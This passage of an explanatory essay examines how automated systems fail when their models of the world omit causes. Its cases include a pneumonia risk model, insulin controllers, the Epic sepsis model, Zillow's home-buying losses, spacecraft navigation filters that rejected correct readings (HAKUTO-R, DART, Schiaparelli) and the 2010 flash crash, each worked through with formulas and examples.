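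Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. It again linked asthma to lower risk. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to lower risk, and the researchers suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care. The researchers suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

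Neither removing nor redrawing the asthma term supplies the missing information. In the invented hospital, a model without the term would give everyone a risk of 8.2 percent, about a third of the true figure for a patient with asthma outside intensive care. Redrawing the term moves the risk in the right direction, but an expert has to guess the size of the effect, because the records come from people who were in hospital. *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* criticises the repair for patching a model built for the wrong question. That criticism seems fair where the model guides treatment, but the model may need no repair for other uses. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the original model is correct for an insurer, who only wants to know how many patients will die under existing care.

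### One insulin dose and four missing causes

An insulin controller also forecasts from an incomplete model, but each new sensor reading shows whether its last forecast was right. In every five-minute cycle, a simple controller calculates

$$\hat{G} = G - S \times I, \qquad I = \sum_j d_j\, r(t - t_j), \qquad \text{dose} = \frac{\hat{G} - G^*}{S}$$

Here $G$ is the reading, $S$ is how far one unit of insulin lowers glucose, and $I$ is the active insulin. Each earlier dose $d_j$, given at time $t_j$, adds to $I$ only the fraction $r$ that has yet to act. These sums leave out the pump's steady background rate, which roughly balances the glucose the liver releases.

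Suppose the sensor reads 200 mg/dL, one unit lowers glucose by 40, and insulin acts evenly over four hours. The pump gave 2 units an hour ago, of which 1.5 are still active, and 1 unit three hours ago, of which 0.25 is still active. These 1.75 active units will lower glucose by 70, so the forecast is 130. That is 20 above the target of 110, so the controller calculates a dose of 0.5 units. The forecast is above 70 and the dose is below the maximum, so the pump delivers the dose. The controller forecasts that glucose will settle at 110.

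The table shows what would happen instead if something outside the model changed and the controller did nothing further. The numbers are again invented.

| What the model omits | What is different | Glucose instead of 110 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | Each unit lowers glucose by 60 | 65 |
| Illness | Each unit lowers glucose by 25 | 144 |
| An unannounced meal | 40 grams of carbohydrate, each adding 4 mg/dL | 270 |
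| A tube blocked for the past hour | Only 0.25 of the 2.25 units acts | 190 and rising |

If glucose starts to climb after an unannounced meal, the controller detects the rise within the next few readings and gives more insulin, which is why automated insulin devices work well even with crude models. But insulin under the skin takes an hour or more to reach its full effect, so glucose rises a long way first. Some of the extra insulin may also still be active after the body has absorbed the meal, which can cause low glucose later.

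Feedback helps less when glucose is falling, because the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered. During exercise, the controller can suspend the background rate of 0.8 units an hour, but half an hour of suspension withholds only 0.4 units and takes effect slowly, so the wearer needs sugar. Commercial systems have an exercise setting that raises the glucose target to around 150 mg/dL, but the wearer has to remember to turn it on, preferably well before starting.

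If the tube is blocked, the controller keeps counting insulin that never reaches the body. It therefore predicts that glucose will fall and delivers too little insulin, though a larger dose would not get through either. Pumps detect a complete blockage from the rising pressure, but this can take hours at a slow delivery rate, and a needle that has slipped out does not raise the pressure. Without insulin, the body breaks down fat and produces acids called ketones, which can become life-threatening.

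A meal, an illness and a blocked insulin tube can all raise the wearer's glucose. A meal requires more insulin, while a blocked tube has to be replaced. A controller that receives only glucose readings and its own record of doses may not distinguish between these causes until much later. Manufacturers mainly address this by asking the wearer to announce meals, check for ketones when glucose stays high, and change the tube if in doubt.

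### What the devices improve

Even with these gaps, automated insulin delivery has done better in trials than the alternatives. In *Six-Month Randomized, Multicenter Trial of Closed-Loop Control in Type 1 Diabetes*, Sue Brown and colleagues (2019) assigned 168 people to either an automated system or a glucose sensor and an ordinary pump. Time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL rose from 61 to 71 percent with the automated system and stayed at 59 percent without it. After adjustment, the difference was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 hours a day, and time below 70 fell slightly. One person using the automated system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of ketones, after the part that carries insulin from the pump into the body failed.

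The benefit extends to type 2 diabetes. Yogish Kudva and colleagues (2025), in *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes*, followed 319 adults who used insulin. Time in the same range rose from 48 to 64 percent with automated delivery and from 51 to 52 percent without it. Participants in both trials ate, exercised and fell ill as usual, so the results include much of the harm from causes the models omit. But they also had training and regular contact with clinicians, so people who get a device with little support may do less well.

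Safety notices describe other ways the devices can fail. In 2024, Tandem Diabetes Care recalled a version of its phone app that kept crashing and restarting, which could drain the pump's battery and stop insulin delivery. The US Food and Drug Administration reported 224 injuries and no deaths. In November 2025, Abbott warned that about three million of its glucose sensors in the United States might give falsely low readings. It had received reports of 736 serious adverse events worldwide and seven deaths that might be connected with the problem. Many people use these sensors without an automated pump, but a controller that received such readings would withhold insulin the wearer needed.

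Neither fault was in a controller's model of the body. Recalls are probably a poor guide to the harm from exercise or missed meals. The instructions already warn about those limits, and a device that works as its instructions describe generally has no defect to recall.

### The Epic sepsis model and distribution shift

A wearer's response to insulin can change within an hour. Hospitals also differ from each other, and the patients in any one hospital change over time. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was built or trained on and those it meets in use. If $x$ is what the model knows about a patient and $y$ is the outcome, then

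$$P_{\text{training}}(x, y) \ne P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

A new hospital may have a different mix of patients, or similar patients may have different outcomes because doctors treat them differently. An omitted cause makes the second problem more likely. If a model relies on asthma as a sign that a patient will receive intensive care, it will fail in a hospital that doesn't send patients with asthma to intensive care.

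In 2018, Epic Systems, whose software holds the medical records of many American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis. It gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold that the hospital sets. Staff still make the treatment decisions, but a missed alert can delay treatment, and too many false alerts lead staff to ignore the model.

In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of the Epic Sepsis Model, testing it on almost 40,000 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine that were not in the data used to build it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model produced alerts for nearly one in five patients, and only 12 percent of those patients had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis,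 as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic disputed the study.

Distribution shift can't account for the whole gap between these AUCs, because the two evaluations counted sepsis differently. Epic identified cases from hospital bills and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and ignored scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but that its definition was not the clinically useful one.

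Epic's definition of sepsis caused a problem similar to the one with the asthma records. The doctor's suspicion influenced both the data and the outcome that the model learned to predict. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so when a doctor suspects sepsis and orders them, the score can rise and the model can appear to have predicted what the doctor already suspected. The model is least useful for patients whom doctors overlook, the group an alert is meant to help.

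The COVID-19 pandemic was a clearer case of shift. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first COVID-19 patients arrived. Daily sepsis alerts rose by 43 percent although the hospitals had 35 percent fewer patients. Some of the extra alerts were surely justified, since the remaining patients were sicker and COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. But *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the University of Michigan's hospital turned the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

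Epic released a second version in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes it as an ensemble of decision trees that each hospital trains on its own patients. It uses Sepsis-3, a standard clinical definition that requires both a suspected infection and signs of organ failure.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems between 2023 and 2025. The new version did better at all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Its AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians recognized sepsis, as indicated by an order for antibiotics or relevant tests.

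False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60 percent of cases, between 13 and 26 percent of the patients who triggered an alert had sepsis. This depends partly on how common sepsis is in a hospital:

$$\text{share of alerts that are right} = \frac{\text{sens} \times p}{\text{sens} \times p + (1 - \text{spec})(1 - p)}$$

Here $p$ is the proportion of patients with sepsis, sens is the proportion of those patients who trigger an alert, and spec is the proportion of patients without sepsis who don't. In Michigan, sens was 0.60, spec was 0.83 and $p$ was 4.1 percent, so 13 percent of alerts were right. If the same model were used with the same sens and spec at a hospital where 1.8 percent of patients had sepsis, only 6 percent of alerts would be right.

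The score needed to catch 60 percent of cases also varied, from 14 in Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected. Some of this variation comes from the models rather than the patients, because each site had trained its own copy, but a hospital still has to check its own figures. The new version generally did better where more patients arrived with sepsis, and worse in specialist hospitals with more complicated cases.

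Under the Sepsis-3 definition, the data still partly depend on doctors' behaviour. The researchers identified suspected infections by orders for a laboratory culture together with antibiotics, so a patient whom nobody suspected or treated does not count as a case. The test of the model also left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model is unreliable at that stage. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases in Michigan. The study did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

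Wong and colleagues report that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Zillow Offers

The American property website Zillow bought houses for three and a half years through a programme called Zillow Offers. Software estimated what a house was worth, and Zillow made a cash offer, carried out light repairs and put the house back on the market. Owners could sell without waiting months for a buyer. Zillow closed the programme in November 2021.

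Zillow's home-buying business depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. On its earnings call, Zillow (2021) told investors that it had aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on each home. Its margin was 5.76 percent in the second quarter of 2021, and it expected a loss of 5 to 7 percent in the fourth. At the third-quarter average sale price of about $387,000, two percentage points would be about $7,700 and a 6 percent loss about $23,000.

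Zillow's executives said that the forecasts had been wrong in both directions. Early in 2021 prices rose faster than the models predicted, so Zillow made more than it expected and decided to buy more houses. Then the growth slowed sharply. Zillow could lose money even if prices kept rising. Suppose a model forecasts that a $400,000 house will gain 1.5 percent a month, but it gains only 0.5 percent. After five months the house is worth about $410,000, which is $21,000 less than the forecast. A company that based its offer on the forecast would probably lose money.

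Delays made this worse, because the longer Zillow held a house, the further its price could move from the forecast. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, as shortages of workers and materials held up repairs.

In its third-quarter results, Zillow (2021) reduced the value of its unsold homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it expected to sell them for. It predicted a further $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff. The final losses on the houses were smaller than expected. The Real Deal's *Zillow reports 880m loss on failed home flipping business* (2022) reports an average loss of about $25,000 a home before interest, and says that the homes sold faster than Zillow expected.

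The model also omitted things that owners know about their houses but software can't easily measure, such as the view or a neighbour who neglects his garden. In *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020) studied companies that buy homes this way. They argue that owners' private knowledge exposes these companies to adverse selection, meaning that the companies tend to get the worse houses. As evidence, they found that the companies avoided the homes that were hardest to price from recorded features, and earned their lowest returns when they did buy such homes.

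An unbiased estimate does not prevent this. Suppose software values a group of similar houses at $400,000, when half are really worth $420,000 and half $380,000. The estimate is right on average. If one in ten owners of the better houses accepts an offer at that price, and five in ten owners of the worse ones do, the company buys five worse houses for every better one. Their average value is about $386,700, so the company overpays by about $13,300 a house. That is more than 3 percent, enough to miss Zillow's two-point target. Testing the software on all the houses would not reveal the overpayment.

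The errors were large enough for this to happen. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021 gives the median error of its public home valuations as 2.65 percent for homes on the market and 7.26 percent for other homes. Owners who sold directly to Zillow could skip listing the house, and Zillow then had no asking price to use. Only about 10 percent of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to the company. The programme may not have used the public valuations, so the median errors above are only a rough guide to its own.

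Zillow said it lost money because nobody could forecast prices accurately enough, but outside analysts put more of the blame on its strategy. In *Flip Flop* (Kiger, 2021), Amit Seru, one of the economists behind the adverse selection study, says that Zillow entered the market late and tried to catch up by buying unusual houses that were hard to value. He adds that it offered more for ordinary houses than its model recommended. If he is right, part of the loss came from managers overriding the model, and a better forecast would not have prevented it.

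The market explanation fits the timing better, because sellers also knew more than Zillow about their houses in the second quarter, when the programme made money. But the two causes can work together. When a market cools, an offer based on last month's growth is too high, and owners who have noticed that there are fewer buyers have a good reason to accept it. To separate the causes, researchers would need the programme's forecasts, offers and sale prices for each house.

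Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the company could have blamed rare events, adjusted its models and carried on. He decided against it because he expected more events that the models would not predict, and because the programme would have had to grow many times larger to make a steady profit. At that size, he said, a similar error could put the whole company at risk.

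## When the system mistakes its own wrong model for a faulty sensor

New sensor readings can make up for a poor environment model, as when an insulin controller detects glucose rising after an unannounced meal. But sensors also fail, and a system that accepts every reading will act on the false ones. Many designers therefore have the software compare each reading with its prediction and discard any that are too far off. This protects the system as long as the prediction is roughly right, but if the model is wrong, the software may discard the readings that would have corrected it.

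### How a navigation filter works

A spacecraft estimates its position and speed with a navigation filter, a program that combines predictions with measurements. The usual kind is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960.

Take a lander's height above the ground. The filter starts from its last estimate and uses the lander's measured acceleration to predict the present height, $\hat{h}^-$. It also needs a model of the ground, because acceleration shows how the lander has moved but not whether the terrain has risen or dropped. A laser rangefinder then measures the height, $y$. The filter compares the two and moves its estimate part of the way towards the measurement:

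$$\hat{h}^+ = \hat{h}^- + K\,(y - \hat{h}^-), \qquad K = \frac{P}{P + R}$$

$P$ is the variance of the prediction (the square of its typical error), and $R$ is the variance of the rangefinder. The gain, $K$, lies between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when $P$ is much larger than $R$, and close to 0 when $P$ is much smaller.

Suppose the predicted height is 2.0 kilometres with a typical error of 80 metres, and the rangefinder has a typical error of 60 metres. The gain is 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0036), or 0.64. A reading of 2.1 kilometres moves the estimate to 2.064 kilometres. The new estimate has a typical error of 48 metres, smaller than that of either the prediction or the rangefinder alone.

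Before the update, most filters apply a rejection rule. Carpenter and D'Souza (2025), in *Navigation Filter Best Practices*, a NASA handbook, give its general form. For a single height, the filter discards the reading if

$$\frac{(y - \hat{h}^-)^2}{P + R} > c$$

With $c = 9$, the filter rejects any reading that differs from the prediction by more than three times the typical difference. The typical difference here is 100 metres, so the limit is 300 metres. If the model is right and the errors follow a bell curve, the filter rejects only about 0.3 percent of good readings.

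Carpenter and D'Souza consider this rule essential on real spacecraft, even when the sensors work perfectly, because the filter's equations treat curved relationships as straight lines. A very large correction would go beyond the range where that approximation holds. NASA's *Navigation Filter Design Best Practices* (2020) counts dozens of missions from the Gemini and Apollo era and more than a hundred Space Shuttle flights with no failure attributed to a filter of this kind.

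### A correct reading that the filter rejects

Suppose the lander crosses the edge of a crater and the ground drops by 3 kilometres, a drop the model does not include. The filter still predicts 2.0 kilometres, but the rangefinder correctly measures 5.0. The difference is ten times the limit, so the filter discards the reading and keeps its prediction. If the lander is descending at 20 metres per second, the filter discards the next readings too.

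| Seconds after the drop | Predicted height (km) | Measured height (km) | Difference (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

After 100 seconds, the software's estimate puts the lander on the ground while it is still 3 kilometres up. If the ground had dropped by only 200 metres, the difference would have been within the limit, and the first reading alone would have corrected 128 metres of the error. The filter can therefore correct small errors in its model but not large ones.

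While the filter accepts no readings, its prediction becomes less certain, so $P$ grows and the limit widens. But if the lander's speed is uncertain by 1 metre per second, the limit takes about 17 minutes to reach 3 kilometres, and this descent takes less than two. If designers fix the limit at 0.3 kilometres, it does not widen.

### HAKUTO-R Mission 1

The Japanese company ispace lost its first lunar lander in much this way. According to ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023), the HAKUTO-R Mission 1 lander began its descent from an altitude of about 100 kilometres on 26 April 2023, Japanese time. On the way to its landing site, it passed over a crater rim, a cliff about 3 kilometres high, and the measured altitude rose sharply. The software treated the jump as a sensor fault and stopped using the altitude readings.

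At the scheduled landing time the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second, as planned, but it was about 5 kilometres above the surface and its estimated height was zero. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then it fell. SpaceNews reports that it hit the Moon at more than 100 metres per second. The cliff accounts for only about 3 kilometres of the 5-kilometre error. ispace does not break down the rest, although an estimate drifts when no measurement corrects it.

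ispace had included the rejection rule on purpose. Ryo Ujiie, its chief technology officer, told reporters that the aim was to make the control system "more robust against a sensor hardware failure". That was a sensible precaution for the original landing site, Lacus Somniorum, a plain with few craters. But after the critical design review in February 2021, ispace moved the landing to the floor of Atlas Crater, which it thought would benefit the mission and its paying customers more. Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that the company chose the new site only a month before the launch in December 2022. It had tested extensively for the plain, and its simulations did not adequately cover the terrain on the way to the crater.

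Draper, an American company, developed the software, but ispace accepted the blame because it had set the requirements. The failure looks like an omission in those requirements, since the rejection rule worked as specified. The crater rim was already on maps of the Moon, but ispace had no step that made someone reconsider the rule when the landing site changed.

### DART and the sensor that was wrong

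NASA's 2005 DART mission (not the later one that struck an asteroid) had nearly the opposite problem. When its estimates and measurements disagreed too much, the software discarded the estimates and restarted from the readings of an inaccurate sensor.

DART (Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology) was supposed to approach a satellite called MUBLCOM and manoeuvre around it without help from the ground. NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results* reports that the first eight hours after the launch on 15 April were normal. DART then began to use propellant much too quickly, and controllers had no radio link they could use to intervene. About 11 hours into a planned 24, it collided with the satellite. Both spacecraft survived, but the $110 million mission met none of its 14 requirements for close-range operations.

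DART compared its estimated position with GPS measurements. Whenever the two differed by too much, the software reset and took its new position and velocity from the main GPS receiver. That receiver's velocity was off by about 0.6 metres per second, which adds up to 108 metres in three minutes if uncorrected. Each reset therefore reintroduced the error, and the estimate drifted away from the measurements until the software reset again. This happened about every three minutes throughout the mission, and the thrusters kept firing in response to the bad data.

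The cycle depended on the gain, which engineers had lowered late in development. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a velocity error $b$ adds $b\,\Delta t$ to the position error $e$ between measurements, and each measurement then removes a fraction $K$ of the total. The error settles where

$$e = (1 - K)(e + b\,\Delta t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad e = \frac{1-K}{K}\, b\,\Delta t$$

With one measurement a second and $b = 0.6$, the error settles at 5.4 metres if the gain is 0.1, but grows towards 59 metres if the gain is 0.01. If the software resets at 50 metres, it does so about every three minutes with the lower gain and never with the higher one. The gains and the limit are invented, so the match with DART's actual reset interval means little. But NASA's investigators also concluded, from pre-flight test data, that the resets would have stopped with the original, higher gain.

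The engineers had lowered the gain because a simulation, after they corrected a missing unit conversion in it, suggested that DART would perform better near the satellite with a lower gain. The launch was close, and nobody tested the change adequately with the flight hardware and software. The simulated GPS receiver also measured velocity perfectly. Most of the team did not know that the resets used this velocity, so they saw no reason to simulate the real receiver's error.

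Bad navigation data alone would probably have only ended the mission early, but the collision also required accurate steering. DART had a laser-based sensor that could measure the direction to the satellite from up to 500 metres away, and also the distance from within 200 metres. The software would switch to distance measurement only if DART flew through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than 2 metres, so it had no accurate measurement of its distance from the satellite, although it could aim at it precisely.

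Collision avoidance began 1 minute 23 seconds before the impact, but it used the same navigation data as the steering. DART was moving forward at 1.5 metres per second when it hit the satellite, while its navigation system estimated that it was 130 metres away and retreating at 0.3 metres per second. The insulin pump's 70 mg/dL rule had the same weakness, because it relied on the forecast whose errors it was supposed to guard against.

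| What went wrong on DART | Type of fault |
|---|---|
| The team never installed a fix for the receiver's known velocity error | Error in execution |
| The requirements allowed velocity errors of up to 2 m/s, but the software could not handle 0.6 | Error in execution |
| Nobody properly tested the late change of gain | Error in execution |
| The simulated receiver had no velocity error | Omission |
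| The switch to distance measurement made no allowance for missing the sphere | Omission |
| The collision-avoidance requirements were too vague to rule out designs that would not work | Omission |
| The failure analysis covered sensors that stopped working, but not sensors that worked badly | Omission |

If the software had tolerated velocity errors of 2 metres per second, as the requirements implied, DART would probably not have hit the satellite. In that sense the cause was an error in execution. But NASA concluded that removing any one of the immediate causes would have prevented the mishap, and some of those causes were omissions. For future spacecraft of this type, the investigators recommended a collision sensor that is completely independent of the main navigation sensors. Such a sensor could have prevented the impact even if nobody had found the velocity error.

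### Schiaparelli

The European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars on 19 October 2016 after the software treated the wrong instrument as faulty. *EXOMARS 2016* (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017) summarises the inquiry. As the parachute inflated, the lander swung faster than its rotation sensor could measure, and the sensor raised a flag. While the flag was up, the software calculated the lander's orientation as if it were turning steadily at the maximum measurable rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The resulting estimate was wrong by about 165 degrees, or nearly upside down.

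The radar then correctly measured the distance $\rho$ to the ground along the lander's axis. The software converted this to a height with $h = \rho \cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the tilt from vertical. For an upright lander at 4 kilometres, an estimated tilt of 165 degrees gives a height of −3.9 kilometres, which is underground.

A consistency check between the radar and the other sensors failed for more than five seconds. The designers had assumed that only a radar fault could cause such a failure. They had also reasoned that the craft could not land without the radar, so after five seconds the software used it anyway and kept the wrong orientation. Because the calculated height was negative, the lander released its parachute and fired its thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. It fell from about 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at 540 kilometres per hour, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli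 landing investigation completed*.

Simple checks could have exposed the error. The inquiry recommended that software confirm that the height is not negative and has not changed by kilometres in a second. The radar echoes were also evidence that the lander was not upside down, since they came from the ground. The engineers had expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, which would have added an error of only about 2 degrees at a rotation of 150 degrees per second. Nobody measured the flag's real duration when they accepted the sensor from its supplier. Tolker-Nielsen reports that the landing would probably have succeeded if the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds.

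### What a looser rule would let in

Raising the limit in the worked example from 0.3 to 3.5 kilometres would make the filter accept the correct reading of 5.0 kilometres, but it would also make it accept false ones. If the lander really is at 2.0 kilometres and a faulty rangefinder reads 5.0, the filter raises its estimate to 3.9 kilometres and the lander brakes too late. The reading differs from the prediction by 3.0 kilometres in both cases, so no limit on that difference can distinguish a faulty rangefinder from a hole in the ground.

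The route affects whether a faulty sensor or a wrong model is the more likely explanation. Suppose there is a 1 in 200 chance that a rangefinder fault will cause such a jump during a descent, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that a plain contains a 3-kilometre drop missing from the model. If the reading jumps while the craft is over the plain, there is a 98 percent chance that the sensor is faulty. On a route that crosses a 3-kilometre crater rim, the drop is certain, and a jump at the rim is almost certainly real. Changing the landing site can therefore make a good rejection rule a bad one, even if the software stays the same.

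The right limit also depends on how much harm each mistake could do. If a glucose reading plunges overnight, the wearer may have low glucose or may just be lying on the sensor, which can make it read low. Ignoring a real low could be fatal, while acting on a false one means withholding insulin for a while, so it makes sense to accept low readings more readily than high ones. A lander's designers have no similarly mild mistake to prefer, because the lander runs out of fuel if its estimated height is too low and hits the ground too fast if the estimate is too high.

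ispace's next lander, Resilience, shows that the danger of sensor faults is real. It crashed on 6 June 2025 after its rangefinder was late in producing valid readings. ispace (2025) confirmed a problem with the rangefinder hardware and ruled out the landing software. The readings were correct only from about a kilometre above the surface, as Mehta, in *Moon Monday #228*, reports, and the rangefinder was a different model from the first lander's because the supplier had discontinued that one. Payload's *ispace blames faulty hardware for failed lunar landing* says that contact ended at a height of 193 metres, with the lander still travelling at 42 metres per second. A better rejection rule would hardly have helped, since discarding bad readings does not supply good ones.

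Rejection limits can also become tighter than anyone intended. Engineers often adjust a filter using the differences between its predictions and the readings it accepted. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) shows that this makes the sensor look too good, because the filter has already rejected the readings with the largest differences. If the filter accepts readings within two standard deviations of its predictions, the variance of the accepted differences is 77 percent of the true value. Engineers who reduced the filter's expected variance to match would raise the share of good readings it rejects from about 5 to about 8 percent, and adjusting it again would raise the share further. The paper's remedy is to divide the measured variance by 0.77, a factor designers can calculate in advance.

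*Kalman Filtering with Uncertain and Asynchronous Measurement Epochs* points out that a delay alone can also cause a filter to reject an accurate measurement. If a lander is descending at 100 metres per second and its camera takes four seconds to process an image, the lander will be 400 metres lower by the time the result is ready.

### Ways to settle the disagreement

The most direct remedy is another sensor that works differently. *Deep Learning-Based Lunar Crater Terrain Relative Navigation* (2026) simulated 500 descents in which a lander found its position by recognising craters in camera images, without an altimeter. The initial position estimate had a typical error of 1 kilometre in each direction, and the filter reduced the average error to between 50 and 100 metres. That error is too large for a touchdown but easily small enough to resolve a 3-kilometre disagreement between a rangefinder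 and a prediction. In the worked example, a camera and a rangefinder that both indicated about 5 kilometres would outweigh a prediction of 2 kilometres.

Kelso (2026), a former Space Shuttle flight director, warns in *Landing is only the beginning* that redundant sensors on lunar landers must not share a weakness. He adds that dust from the lander's exhaust can degrade optical measurements near the ground, and this could affect both a camera and a laser. If each of two sensors fails in one descent in 200, and the failures are independent, both fail in one descent in 40,000. But if a common cause disables both in one descent in 1,000, double failures are about 40 times as frequent.

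Software can also run several filters at once, each assuming a different explanation for the disagreement. One might assume that the rangefinder has failed, and another that the ground has dropped by an unknown amount. The software then gives more weight to whichever filter better predicts later readings. If the measured height keeps falling by 20 metres a second, exactly as fast as the lander descends, the rangefinder is probably not stuck or returning random numbers, but a constant error of 3 kilometres would produce the same readings. The method can also choose only among explanations its designers listed, and Schiaparelli's designers had listed only a radar fault.

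Carpenter and D'Souza recommend a simpler check, which compares the main filter with a backup estimate that takes in no new measurements. This would help if bad measurements had corrupted the main filter, but it would not have helped at a crater rim missing from the model, because the backup would have used the same model of the ground.

A third option is to readmit rejected data. For example, if 20 rejected readings in a row are consistent with one another, the software could treat its own prediction as doubtful. Carpenter and D'Souza describe a method in which the filter then keeps its estimate but resets its uncertainty. If the reset raises the typical error of the 2.0-kilometre prediction to 3 kilometres, the gain becomes almost 1 and the next reading moves the estimate to 5.0 kilometres. They also advise giving operators a command that forces the filter to accept a type of measurement.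 But DART and Schiaparelli both readmitted sensor data automatically and still failed. DART failed because it took in a wrong velocity along with the position, and Schiaparelli failed because it combined a correct distance with a wrong orientation. Readmission is safe only if the software also checks the other quantities used in the estimate.

Some filters reduce the weight of a suspicious reading instead of discarding it. *Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for some of its camera measurements by multiplying the assumed sensor variance:

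$$\tilde{R} = R \times \max\left(1, \frac{q}{c}\right), \qquad q = \frac{(y - \hat{h}^-)^2}{P + R}$$

In the worked example, $q$ is 900 and $c$ is 9, so the filter treats the rangefinder's variance as 100 times larger. The gain drops from 0.64 to 0.017, and the first reading moves the estimate by 52 metres. If the prediction's typical error stays at 80 metres, about 30 readings will bring the estimate back within the normal limit. A broken rangefinder would pull a correct estimate away just as quickly, so the method mainly gains time for some other check. The filter in the same paper still rejects outlying tracks of image features outright, using a limit its authors chose by trial and error in simulations.

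An earlier warning would also gain time. *Co-State Based Data Fusion and Risk Aware Filtering for Spacecraft Navigation* (2026) applied a different measure of inconsistency to data from a failed Indian lunar landing. It rose earlier than the filter's usual measure, which compares readings with predictions. An analysis of one failed flight after the fact can't show how often the new measure would raise a false alarm.

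Lunar landing companies have mostly turned to better sensors. ispace changed its software after the first crash, and SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace's Mission 2* (2025) reports that the company believes the changes worked. The second flight barely tested them, however, because the rangefinder gave valid readings so late. ispace then decided to reselect its landing sensors and expand their testing, at a cost of up to 1.5 billion yen across its next two missions. Those landers will carry additional vision-based sensors, according to *Private Japanese moon lander crashed due to laser errors, ispace says*.

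Camera-based navigation also relies on models that engineers have to check against real landings. ESA's *LandCam-X* (2026) describes a camera built for this purpose that will fly on the American lander Griffin-1. The camera will film the descent while the lander records its own position, speed and orientation. Engineers on Earth can then reconstruct the landing and test their vision-based navigation software against it.

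## When other actors respond to the system

Some parts of a system's environment react to what it does, while others, such as the crater rim below a lander, do not. Traders change their orders when a program starts selling, and doctors change a patient's treatment when software predicts a poor outcome. A satellite on a collision course with a spacecraft may have its own avoidance software. An environment model that treats such behaviour as fixed can be accurate before the system is deployed and become inaccurate once it starts operating.

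Suppose a fund's execution algorithm has learned from last year's records that selling 1,000 shares lowers the price by one cent. Other firms' programs then learn to recognise its regular orders and sell ahead of them, and the same 1,000 shares now lower the price by three cents. In symbols, the result $y$ of an action $a$ also depends on everyone else's response $r$, which depends on the rule $\pi$ that the system follows:

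$$y = f(a, r(\pi))$$

The old records contain only responses to whatever came before $\pi$, so collecting more of them doesn't help.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, investigated the plunge and recovery of US share prices on the afternoon of 6 May 2010. Their joint findings are dated 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the findings at length.

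At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an unusually volatile day, a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. E-minis are futures contracts that track the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The group used an algorithm that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

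High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first buyers. Other firms bought E-minis and sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling to the stock market. In 13 minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini began to recover after the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades were made at least 60 percent above or below the shares' 2:40 prices.

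The 9 percent rule uses volume as a proxy for how much selling the market can absorb, which is reasonable when buyers want to keep what they buy. On 6 May, much of the volume came from fast traders passing contracts among themselves, known as the "hot potato" effect. Kyle argues in *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash* that this burst of volume made the algorithm sell faster, which probably increased the algorithm's temporary effect on the price.

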